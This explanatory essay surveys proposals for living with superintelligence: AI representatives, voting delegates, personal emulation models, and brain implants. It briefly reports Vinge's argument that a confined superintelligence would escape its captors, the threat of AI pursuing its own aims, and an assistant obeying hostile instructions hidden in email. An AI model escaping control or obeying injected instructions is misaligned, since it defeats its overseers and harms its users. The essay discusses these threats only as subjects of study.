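# Human-AI pairing and cognitive augmentation as responses to superintelligence

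## The problem these proposals answer and the forms they take

Human-AI pairing and cognitive augmentation are two families of proposals for how people could live with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Pairing joins one person to one or more AI systems that act under that person's name or direction. Augmentation uses tools, implants or biological changes to extend what a person can think and do.

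The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, the first such machine could design a better one, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

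Most current work on that condition is called alignment, which means making an AI pursue the aims of whoever it answers to. That might be a company, a government or a single user, and an AI that pursues a company's aims may do little for the user. An AI "aligned to a person" pursues that person's aims.

There would be much less reason to strengthen anyone if alignment worked reliably for everybody. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave an early argument for doubting that people could keep control. He thought a ban would fail because each advance brings such a large competitive advantage that anyone who abstains lets someone else get there first. He expected a confined machine to escape, just as a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would find a way out over some years of the person's own time. Rules built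 into the machine, if strict enough to work, would leave it weaker than rivals without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Vinge thought people still had some freedom over the starting conditions, including whether humans themselves might become smarter.

The argument is weaker than it looks when applied to alignment itself. The prisoner in the house already wants to leave, whereas alignment aims to produce an AI that doesn't want to. The point about rules depends on a prediction about how markets behave, and companies already sell models they have trained to refuse many requests. Still, anyone who thinks alignment might fail or arrive late has a reason to want a second plan.

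### Two threats

The plans answer two different dangers, which often get run together.

One threat is the AI itself pursuing its own aims. The worst outcome is the physical extinction of the human race, the first danger Vinge listed.

The other danger is that people lose their influence because nobody needs them. No machine has to disobey for this to happen. Employers pay people because they need the work, and governments listen to people partly because they need taxes and soldiers. Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work. He also repeated a remark by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that governments might decide they no longer need citizens. The slow form of this loss, without a sudden takeover, is now called gradual disempowerment.

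Solving either problem can leave the other unsolved. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is still well suited to replacing the owner's staff, and a country whose citizens all have secure jobs and votes has no special protection against a superintelligence with aims of its own.

### From Ashby to Vinge

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) began by observing that tests find almost nobody with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. He argued that looking for a cleverer leader to solve society's problems was therefore like the Romans trying to breed stronger slaves. The engine transformed physical work by letting a little power control a lot of it, and Ashby wanted to do the same for thought.

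Ashby treated intelligence as selection. Producing possible answers is easy, and even a noisy vacuum tube can do it, but picking the right one is hard. Selection can be amplified in two stages, as in Ashby's example of a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green takes one bit of selection. That choice leads the man's secretary to find Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

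For a large problem, the designer would state the conditions to meet. Ashby suggested fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a family income of at least £500 a year. A machine coupled to the economy would then keep forcing changes until all the conditions held. Ashby's homeostat worked this way on a small scale, trying settings from a random stock of about 300,000 combinations until four needles stood at their centres.

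In this amplifier, the person picks the goal and a separate machine does the thinking, so the person becomes no cleverer, despite the name. Today the machine would be called an AI, and it has a very plain form of the alignment problem. It would hold three numbers steady regardless of the effect on anything the designer forgot to list.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people and computers share the work of thinking. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into comparable units. A computer could take over that preparation, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the improbable cases that no program covered. Licklider admitted that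 he had studied only himself, but supporters of pairing still have roughly this division of labour in mind.

Licklider offered human-computer symbiosis as an interim plan, conceding that machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its functions in the end. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little militarily significant thinking before 1980, which left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," Licklider wrote. He also described a bad form of partnership, found in some large automated systems of the 1950s, in which the remaining operators did whatever the engineers had found infeasible to automate and were there "more to help than to be helped".

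Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) proposed improving the whole system of a trained human and the tools, language and methods that person uses, rather than the brain or the computer alone. He thought raw intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's effectiveness, so he expected the gains to come from the rest of the system. In his example, an architect at a large screen tries out a building on a hillside with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, but the architect makes every design decision.

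Engelbart also proposed taking the quickest gains first, beginning with computer programming, and using the added ability to get the next ones. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, but with people still involved in each round of improvement.

In 1993 Vinge presented "Intelligence Amplification" as an alternative route to superhuman intelligence, and probably an easier one, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He proposed projects including chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, networks that would make a group more capable than its members, and direct links to the nervous system. He guessed that sending even 100 bits per second into the brain would greatly help stroke patients, and that the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second if researchers could place the electrodes precisely enough.

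Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was also clearly safer, but reported that he hadn't. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite" and that humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry that a mind designed from scratch might lack. This is a serious problem for all of these proposals, because a much smarter human is not automatically aligned with anyone else.

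### Where the added thinking sits

Current proposals differ most usefully in where the extra thinking takes place.

In one form of pairing, each person would have an AI representative, a separate agent aligned to that person that advises them and pursues their interests. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, describes something close to this. Borrowing Licklider's vocabulary, the paper calls an agent "symbiotic" if it follows its user's situation continuously and acts under a standing mandate that the user can revoke. Ferreira separates the mandate from ownership. The owner, who may well be a vendor, keeps the agent running and can shut it down, so a person can have full authority over a representative without controlling whether it stays on.

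One proposed form of pairing is a merge, in which a brain-computer interface (a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both) would connect a person and an AI so closely that the two work as a single mind.

Human-AI pairing can take the form of a shared working process. The person has no implant and is a "cyborg" only in the loose sense of working so closely with a language model that the two function as one thinker. Engelbart's architect is the obvious precursor.

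Or it can sit in an improved brain, so that the person thinks better with no machine attached.

The borders between these forms are not sharp. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (niplav, 2021) points out that a person at a keyboard can probably do everything on a computer that a person with an implant can, only more slowly. On that view, many proposed merges differ from cyborg proposals only in having a faster interface.

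| Form | What someone must invent | What supporters must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent (AI representative) | An AI that learns one person's aims and reliably pursues them | Whoever runs the AI leaves it loyal, and one person's AI still counts for something against stronger ones |
| Brain link (merge) | Safe implants that carry far more information in and out of the brain, and a way for brain and AI to share a thought | The AI at the other end is already aligned, and the human half does not hold the pair back |
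| Shared working process (cyborg) | Better methods and interfaces for steering language models; the models exist | The person keeps adding something that the model lacks |
| Improved brain | A biological means of raising intelligence well above today's range | There is time for it to work, and the smarter people use their ability for everyone's benefit |

The forms address the two threats differently. An AI representative is mainly an answer to the loss of influence. It assumes that someone has already learned to align an AI, which is most of the answer to the other threat. Making humans smarter does nearly the reverse. Smarter humans might solve alignment, but people who weren't enhanced would be no more necessary to the economy than before. Working as one unit with a language model could also help with alignment research, and could keep the people who do it employable for as long as they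 add something.

Supporters of the brain link often present it as protection against AI itself. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, looked for a clear account of how merging would make an AI safe and found none. The link adds nothing to the safety of an AI that is already aligned, and if it can write to neurons, it gives an unaligned AI a direct route into a human nervous system, which did not evolve to resist attack at that level. A link might still let its users keep up with machines for a while, which is relevant to the second threat.

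### The pace they race against

All of this has to be ready in time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress with the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled humans on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and found the task length, measured in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes much faster than the human did. The tasks are mostly software work with clear criteria for success. The human times are for competent newcomers to the project, and someone who already knew the code would need less time.

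In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take humans far longer in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives the doubling time on METR's earlier plot as four months, or a factor of eight per year. From 2019 through 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, or somewhat under a factor of four per year.

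Forecasters who follow this closely have underestimated how fast the horizon is growing. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January she had guessed it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for the newest model was already around 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was imprecise (95 per cent interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because the old test had too few long tasks left to separate the best models.

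Part of the speed probably comes from AI itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports METR's view that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is right, Engelbart's strategy of using each gain to get the next is working, but machines are supplying much of the gain.

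Progress is uneven. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for pairing because Licklider left people the work of judging what is worth doing and whether it has been done well.

Naam (2026) goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the well-known curves badly overstate what AI does in real jobs. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements, at an 80 per cent success rate, are 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times what Google sees. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which is a delay of 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon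 also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If so, the delay is longer by an unknown amount.

Even 20 months would help a lot in learning to work with a language model, because a person can start today. That is almost no help to a plan to raise a generation with better brains, since a child conceived this month will leave school in about 2045.

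## The case for giving every person a loyal AI representative

An AI representative doesn't require surgery or waiting for a new generation, so it could arrive sooner than most alternatives. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a short and direct case for it in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). The phrase "intelligence curse" comes from the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil has little reason to educate its citizens or keep them content, and one funded by the output of machines might have even less.

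### Greenblatt's three proposals

Greenblatt proposes giving every person an AI that is aligned to them and competitive, meaning about as good as the AI everyone else is using. It would advise them and act for them when instructed. It would also warn them when they were about to lose power, for example when shareholders no longer really controlled a company or when a democracy was about to stop answering to its voters. If a person seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, the AI would tell them, unless they had asked it not to. Greenblatt thinks this would resolve most of the problem if people got their representatives early, while they still had some power.

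He wrote the post in about an hour and a half. He worries more about AI that pursues its own aims than about gradual disempowerment, and representatives are little help against that.

Greenblatt proposes that outside firms build the representatives under mandatory interoperability. A law or an industry norm would make AI companies open their models to these firms for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further to change its behaviour. An outside firm could train all of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) towards any objective it chose, rather than only writing instructions for the model. Firms would compete to sell the version most faithful to its user. Inspectors could check that the AI company wasn't tampering with the process, or the company could hand its weights to several secure third parties that would provide the access instead. Greenblatt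 compares the proposal to rules that separate a telephone network from the services running over it, and to Chromium, the engine shared by several competing browsers.

Publishing the weights for anyone to download would be a simpler way to spread power, but Greenblatt thinks it would be hard to make the companies do this and dangerous if they did, partly because of bioweapons. Under interoperability, the companies would still earn money from their models and could keep a filter against bioweapons misuse. But they would have to sell access as a commodity, without terms of service that let them decide what a representative may do.

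A commenter on the post doubted that fine-tuning would help much, arguing that companies already train their models to be helpful, that most people have little personal data that a model couldn't read in a prompt, and that the companies' power comes from their profits and from having better models than the public. Another commenter replied that competition could reduce those profits, and that fine-tuning could let the public safely use models that would be too dangerous to give away. This is a fair answer on profits, but the companies would still have the better models.

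Greenblatt's remaining proposal addresses this gap by improving public understanding of AI through transparency, demonstrations and more frequent releases of new models. Frequent releases would let people see what is coming while they can still bargain over it, and would keep representatives closer to the models companies use internally. At the pace of METR's earlier plot, a representative running on a model one year behind would face rivals that can handle tasks eight times as long. Greenblatt suspects that progress may be too fast for public awareness to do much good.

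Greenblatt gives low priority to tools that make people working with AI more productive, because companies already have a huge incentive to build them and they may also speed up AI progress. Drago and Laine disagree because they want to keep people useful for as long as possible, so that many can build savings and a stake in the AI economy before their work loses its value. Those assets matter for Greenblatt's plan too, because a representative can't do much for someone who has nothing to invest.

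### Strategy-stealing

Greenblatt expects people with good representatives to be able to "strategy steal". The term comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). In his example, an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and humans together keep 99 per cent. Christiano credits this argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

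The case depends on the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, and they need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources, because an aligned AI can make exactly the same investments as an unaligned one, with the money going into a different bank account.

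Greenblatt applies the argument to a person competing with everyone else. Suppose a person has a share *s* of all influence and multiplies their influence by *g* in a year, while everyone else multiplies theirs by *h*. The person's new share is *sg* / (*sg* + (1 − *s*)*h*). If *g* equals *h*, the share stays at *s*. If *g* stays smaller, the share shrinks every year and the losses compound. A group that starts with 1 per cent of all wealth and earns 5 per cent a year, while everyone else earns 10 per cent, has about 0.4 per cent after 20 years. The representative is meant to raise *g* to *h* by investing as well as a bank's AI and spotting a bad contract or a bad law just as early. This is why Greenblatt insists that the representative be competitive, and why the researcher Jan Kulveit asked in reply whether states and companies would have stronger ones.

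Even if strategy-stealing works perfectly, it only preserves people's existing shares of resources and influence, however unequal, and it can't protect wages from automation. A renter with no savings who lost their job to automation would have little left besides a vote.

The argument also applies less clearly to one person than to a large group. Someone with $10,000 cannot copy a strategy that begins with building a chip factory, though they can buy shares in a company that builds one. Christiano noted that where a parliament's obscure rules favour some values over others, copying strategies may be possible only for groups, and only if they could set up a different parliament. Representatives would probably have to pool the money and votes of the people they represent to get the full benefit.

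Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If every smart AI inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips.

Ordinary spending is another problem. If the AI with 1 per cent of resources devotes all of them to future influence and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of the total effort is 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent. The same arithmetic applies between people, which disadvantages anyone who spends most of their income on rent and food. Christiano points out that a majority could recover some of this lost influence by taxing savers.

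People are also easier to influence than a fixed goal. If an AI's aim is "whatever Paul wants", a rival can change what the AI does by persuading Paul. Paul could avoid this by talking to hardly anyone, but most people would be unwilling to do that.

Threats can't always be copied either. Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano at length under the post, shows why with a small game in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. Players A and B take turns, with A going first. On each turn, a player can press a button, pass, or surrender and let the other win. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60 per cent chance that the presser wins and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If both pass, they have equal chances of winning. Each player values winning at 3 and a loss for both at 0, but A values a win by B at 2, while B values a win by A at 0.

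If the turn reaches B, B will press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 from passing. A expects this, so for A passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A therefore surrenders at once, and B wins without pressing, only because A has more to lose from a fight. The symmetry argument only covers contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, which isn't the case in a world with weapons. A loyal representative for a cautious person might correctly advise them to give in.

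Wei Dai also objected, in a comment on Christiano's post, that people make mistakes and an AI that respects those mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. Christiano replied that he had broad instructions in mind, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and that the AI would work out the rest. Wei Dai thought this was inconsistent with Christiano's earlier examples of safe AI, which followed much narrower instructions, like scheduling an appointment. The disagreement matters a lot for representatives, because one that clears every investment with its person will be slow and will inherit their errors, but without those checks it would be running their affairs for them.

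Christiano concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason with. He also thought that a large coalition wouldn't have to rely on it, since a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. People need political power as well as money to do that.

### Delegates that vote

Most people vote every few years and have no time to study the bills in between. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI delegate trained to reflect their opinions, moral intuitions and views on public spending. The delegates would read every bill and vote on it, which would bring back direct democracy. Citizens would decide how much freedom to allow their delegates and could vote themselves instead. Lavi credits a similar idea to Gudiño in 2018. A 2024 version by Gudiño and colleagues used "digital twins" built from much less information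 (a few demographic facts and some choices between pairs of policies) and ran them only in simulation.

Lavi acknowledges problems with the idea. The delegates would learn about the world mostly from digital media, so a successful lie could quickly change a huge number of votes. She suggests letting citizens choose their delegates' sources and using separate procedures for different levels of law, much as constitutions are harder to change than ordinary statutes. She answers the objection that voters would lose anonymity by arguing that armies and banks manage to keep secrets online, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. This isn't very convincing, because secret ballots also protect people from bosses or relatives who want to check how they voted. If a delegate can explain its votes to its owner, a boss or relative looking over the owner's shoulder can see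 the explanation too.

Lavi considers power the most pressing worry. A central actor would have to organise the system, then step aside after it had taken away most of that actor's power. She admits that this is almost paradoxical and falls back on a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that if nobody develops the model, nobody will ever adopt it.

In *Constituency-sized AI congress?*, Helm-Burger (2024) proposed giving each person in a constituency a debate agent trained on their preferences and values. The agents would argue at superhuman speed until they had drafted the best compromises they could find, and the constituents would hold the final vote on those. Helm-Burger suggested trying this on small, politically polarised groups, where researchers could compare the results with what the groups achieve by themselves.

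A reply to the post pointed out that people often want conflicting things. Many Americans, for example, want cheap housing but no new building near their own homes. An agent has to trade one against the other, and after a long negotiation its owner may struggle to tell whether it chose as they would have. Helm-Burger agreed that checking this is tricky and said people could tell their agents to be blunter and less strategic. That would make an agent easier to check, but probably worse at negotiating.

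### Training a model on one person

All of these schemes need an AI that knows what its person wants, which takes more than a short list of facts about that person. Laine, replying to Greenblatt, agreed that aligning an AI to a user would probably take fine-tuning. In the economy that Drago and Laine imagine, every agent belongs to one person and depends on that person's taste and practical knowledge. The agent's earnings count as its owner's income, and the state taxes the owner. Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

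*Guardian Angels*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2025, revised June 2026), contains the most detailed plan for the training. Gwern wants to replace the all-purpose assistant with a model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences. The person decides what is worth doing, much as a company's board does, and the model does it or directs other agents to.

Current assistants mostly remember a user by keeping notes and rereading them. Gwern would instead change the model's weights, using an old technique called dynamic evaluation. The model predicts the next piece of the person's text, compares its prediction with what the person wrote, and adjusts its weights slightly. It never stops learning, so a correction stays in the model after the session ends. Training on new text can make a model forget old skills, and Gwern would prevent this by mixing in a little general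 text, at an extra cost of perhaps 5 per cent.

The model would also generate questions for its owner and train on the answers. Gwern suggests choosing the questions by training several slightly different copies of the model and seeing where they disagree, because those are the points where the model needs more information about its owner. The owner should get many questions at first and later only a few hard ones each day. A permanent log of everything would let the owner train a newer model from the same history.

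Gwern speculates that such a model would also be harder to trick. An ordinary assistant may obey a hostile instruction hidden in an email because it follows instructions from anyone, whereas a model with a settled identity would read the email as its person would. This hope is reasonable, but there is no finished guardian angel to test it on. The planned prototype is a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, trained on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own writing, including over a million chat messages.

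Hardly anyone has a gigabyte of their own writing. *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation*, a response to the essay, suggests solving this shortage by recording people's screens, which would collect far more intimate data. A researcher could then test the model by showing it a browsing session with ten posts and checking whether it predicts which ones the person responds to.

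Gwern rules out ordinary cloud services for hosting the AI and its user's data, because people in the United States lose much of their constitutional privacy protection over information they give to a company. Home computers would keep the legal protection, but they are exposed to thieves, relatives and power cuts, and few people want to maintain a server. Gwern settles on dedicated, tamper-proof cloud servers with encrypted connections. Each server would provide attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running, so its user could check that the operator hadn't changed it.

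| Proposal | Who runs the AI | What it can do for its person |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's representative | Competing firms fine-tune models that AI companies build | Advise, invest and act on instruction |
| Drago and Laine's user-aligned agent | As many different operators as possible, including users | Earn income that belongs to its person |
| Helm-Burger's debate agent | Not specified | Negotiate a proposal for people to vote on |
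| Lavi's delegate | A central body sets it up and the citizen directs it | Cast one vote on every bill |
| Gwern's guardian angel | A startup, on sealed servers | Anything its person delegates, including command of other agents |

Lavi's scheme is the most equal, since each vote counts once however much computing power went into deciding it. In a negotiation or a market, the better AI usually gets more. Gwern thinks designers should plan for a guardian angel that costs over $1,000 a month, and would sell it first to people like chief executives and researchers. Providing one to everyone on Earth at that price would cost roughly $100 trillion a year, most of the world's economic output. Gwern cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the cost of a given level of AI performance about threefold each year, and at that rate $1,000 becomes about $12 in four years. But the $12 would buy a model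 that is four years old by then, and a representative has to compete with new ones.

*Design Sketches*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes less ambitious versions. An AI adviser could give a quick expert briefing before a decision, or act as a patient coach that asks probing questions and sometimes challenges the user. Neither role requires a copy of anyone's personality, and both are much closer to what companies can already build.

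### What companies sell now

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced his aim of giving everyone "personal superintelligence". In an August 2026 essay, he promised each person "an exceptionally capable personal agent" that would work around the clock on their health, career, finances and relationships. Meta launched a personal AI agent, Muse, a month later, according to the Associated Press (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

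Muse is a personal agent, a consumer product that runs continuously, has access to its user's data and acts on their behalf. Users message it in its own app or on WhatsApp. It can send an email, book travel or draw up a year's exercise plan, and Meta says it can also fill in forms and negotiate. It launched only for adults in the United States.

An AI representative needs access to a lot of private information to be much use. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) likens Muse to a computer on Meta's servers that can connect to and control a user's email, calendar or health information. Each user gets a separate virtual machine, a walled-off software computer that holds the agent and the data. Meta has promised to keep conversations away from its advertising business, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates for you* (Constantin, 2026).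 *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Muse plans a task by itself but waits for authorisation before carrying it out, and that a second agent called Sentinel watches for anything the user hasn't approved.

Rivals appeared within weeks. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler, in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), credits the startup Instinct with starting the current wave, and lists OpenAI's Dots, GrokBot, Copilot and Anthropic's Duet alongside Muse. Dots has no app of its own. Muse still topped Apple's App Store six weeks after launch, though Siegler also writes that most people "still have absolutely no idea what to do with" these assistants.

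He is most impressed that the assistants act without being asked. They monitor an inbox, a calendar and a to-do list, and remind their user about a deadline buried in a message or find an old email that answers a question in a new one. He thinks this saves perhaps five minutes a task. His evidence is his own early use of Muse and Dots. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that the assistants have yet to be proven safe for users and helpful for businesses.

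Muse already has some of the features that Greenblatt's proposal needs. It acts on instruction, runs all day and raises issues without being asked. But Meta builds, trains and hosts the model, and users can't take their Muse to another firm for retraining, so its loyalty depends on the company's promises. The product also does little to protect anyone's influence. Meta advertises help with shopping, schedules and personal goals. An agent that watches its user's inbox will catch a missed deadline, but it would have to monitor a company to notice promptly that shareholders had lost control of it.

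## The case for joining brains to AI through implants and other interfaces

A personal agent like Muse learns what its user wants from typed messages and their inbox. Supporters of brain-computer interfaces think these channels carry too little information. They argue that as AI gets faster, people will drop out of the process because they can't follow what it is doing or tell it what they want quickly enough.

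### The argument for a merge

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, bases his argument on bandwidth, the amount of information a connection carries each second. People send information to a computer through their fingers or their voice, which is extremely slow for a computer. With enough bandwidth, Musk thinks, an AI could become a "tertiary layer" of the mind, on top of the limbic system (which handles drives like hunger) and the cortex (which does most deliberate thinking). niplav quotes the writer Tim Urban's 2017 account of this idea, in which a person whose AI had just solved a problem would think "Aha! I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an internal debate.

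Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a different reason in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, so humans and AI should be on one team. He assumed that people would build superhuman AI, and that humans could then either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. He used "merge" loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun because phones and social media feeds were directing what people did and how they felt.

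This argument has a gap. Connecting humans to an AI doesn't change what either side wants, so a merge would prevent the conflict only if it also solved the alignment problem by giving both sides the same aims.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long forecast that people will merge with AI by 2045. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil became an adviser in September to Subsense, a startup working on a brain interface, and said at the announcement that smartphones slow people's access to AI.

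In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto from October, Saturnin Pugnet (2026) calls the mismatch between human and machine speed "the bandwidth problem". AI keeps getting more capable, while people still steer it with keyboards and screens. Pugnet contrasts "alignment-by-control", which constrains the machine from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values and intentions to it directly. He expects control to work for only a few more years, and thinks people have little time to settle the terms of integration before AI becomes too powerful to steer.

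A commentator in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds. The commentator argues that holding the technology back would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, so society will probably accept the risks, and people will need a faster "fusion of man and machine" to keep control of the world.

### What the device would have to read and write

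Supporters have several different ideas of how these interfaces could help. An earlier post that niplav cites distinguishes three: enhancement, merging, and using brain data to help with alignment.

Enhancement would make the person more capable. niplav's examples include looking up a fact silently during a conversation, holding about 11 items in working memory instead of 7, and sending someone a mental model instead of explaining it. The silent lookup would require a device to read an unspoken question from the brain and write the answer back in a form the brain can use. Sending a mental model is harder because the device would have to read a whole structure of ideas from one brain and write it into another that stores ideas differently.

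Writing information into the brain is far behind reading it out. Much of the research on writing aims to restore sight. The poster programme of The Brain and the Chip (2026), a conference on neural interfaces, includes work with a blind participant whose implant stimulates the visual cortex to produce phosphenes, or spots of light. There is no comparable way to write a fact into the brain. Other devices stimulate the brain to change how it is working. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Miao, 2026) reviews systems that measure brain activity and adjust their stimulation in response. These systems treat conditions such as epilepsy, depression and chronic pain, while attempts to improve thinking in healthy people are still exploratory.

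Merging a brain with an AI would require reading from and writing to the brain at the same time, probably across large parts of it. It would also require a way to translate between the numbers inside an AI model and a person's thoughts.

Using brain data to help with alignment only requires reading signals from the brain. When people train an AI by rating its answers, each rating carries very little information. A recording of the rater's brain might also show that an answer was funny, or that it was correct but made the rater uneasy. Researchers could also train a model to predict a person's brain signals along with their sentences, in the hope that it would learn to think more like a person. *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) describes an early system along these lines, which detects the "that's not what I meant" response in a user's brainwaves so that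 an AI can correct itself.

Brain data is the most achievable of the three because collecting it might not require surgery. But researchers would still have to work out which signals correspond to which reactions, and show that an AI learns more from the recordings than from asking people a few extra questions. Even an AI that learned exactly what people want might not act on it.

### How an implant turns brain activity into words

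Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, received the first Neuralink implant on 28 January 2024. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

The electrodes pick up the small electrical signals that nearby neurons produce when they fire. Different neurons fire more for different intended movements, even when the signal never reaches the muscles. During calibration, the user attempts a known set of movements, and a program called a decoder learns which firing patterns go with each. In the simplest decoders, the cursor's speed in each direction is a weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates, and calibration sets the weights.

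Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes how two participants in a trial of the BrainGate interface typed by attempting finger movements. A decoder turned these attempts into letters, and a language model corrected the result. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. Speech implants work similarly, except that the user tries to speak and the decoder detects the brain activity that would normally move the lips and tongue.

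These devices mostly read attempted movements. Arbaugh's implant gave him control of a cursor, although Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI fused into his brain.

Even that depends on hardware that may not last. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that only 10 to 15 per cent were working in Arbaugh's brain, compared with 39 per cent, or about 400, in the second recipient's.

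### What implants could do by late 2026

Neuralink had 21 users in January and more than 30 by late November. The January figure comes from *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (Tesla North, 2026), a fan site's report of the company's own figures. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reported on 26 November that the US Food and Drug Administration had let the company start what Neuralink calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial collects the evidence needed to apply for permission to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, and Neuralink hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will run (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

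China may already be past this stage. The anonymous blog Live in the Future says that in March China's regulator approved an implant from the company Neuracle for adults with spinal cord injuries in the neck.

Tesla North reports that one of the company's participants exceeded 10 bits per second in cursor control within his first week, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. In this kind of test, a bit is a choice between two equally likely targets, so picking the right target out of 1,024 once a second would be 10 bits per second.

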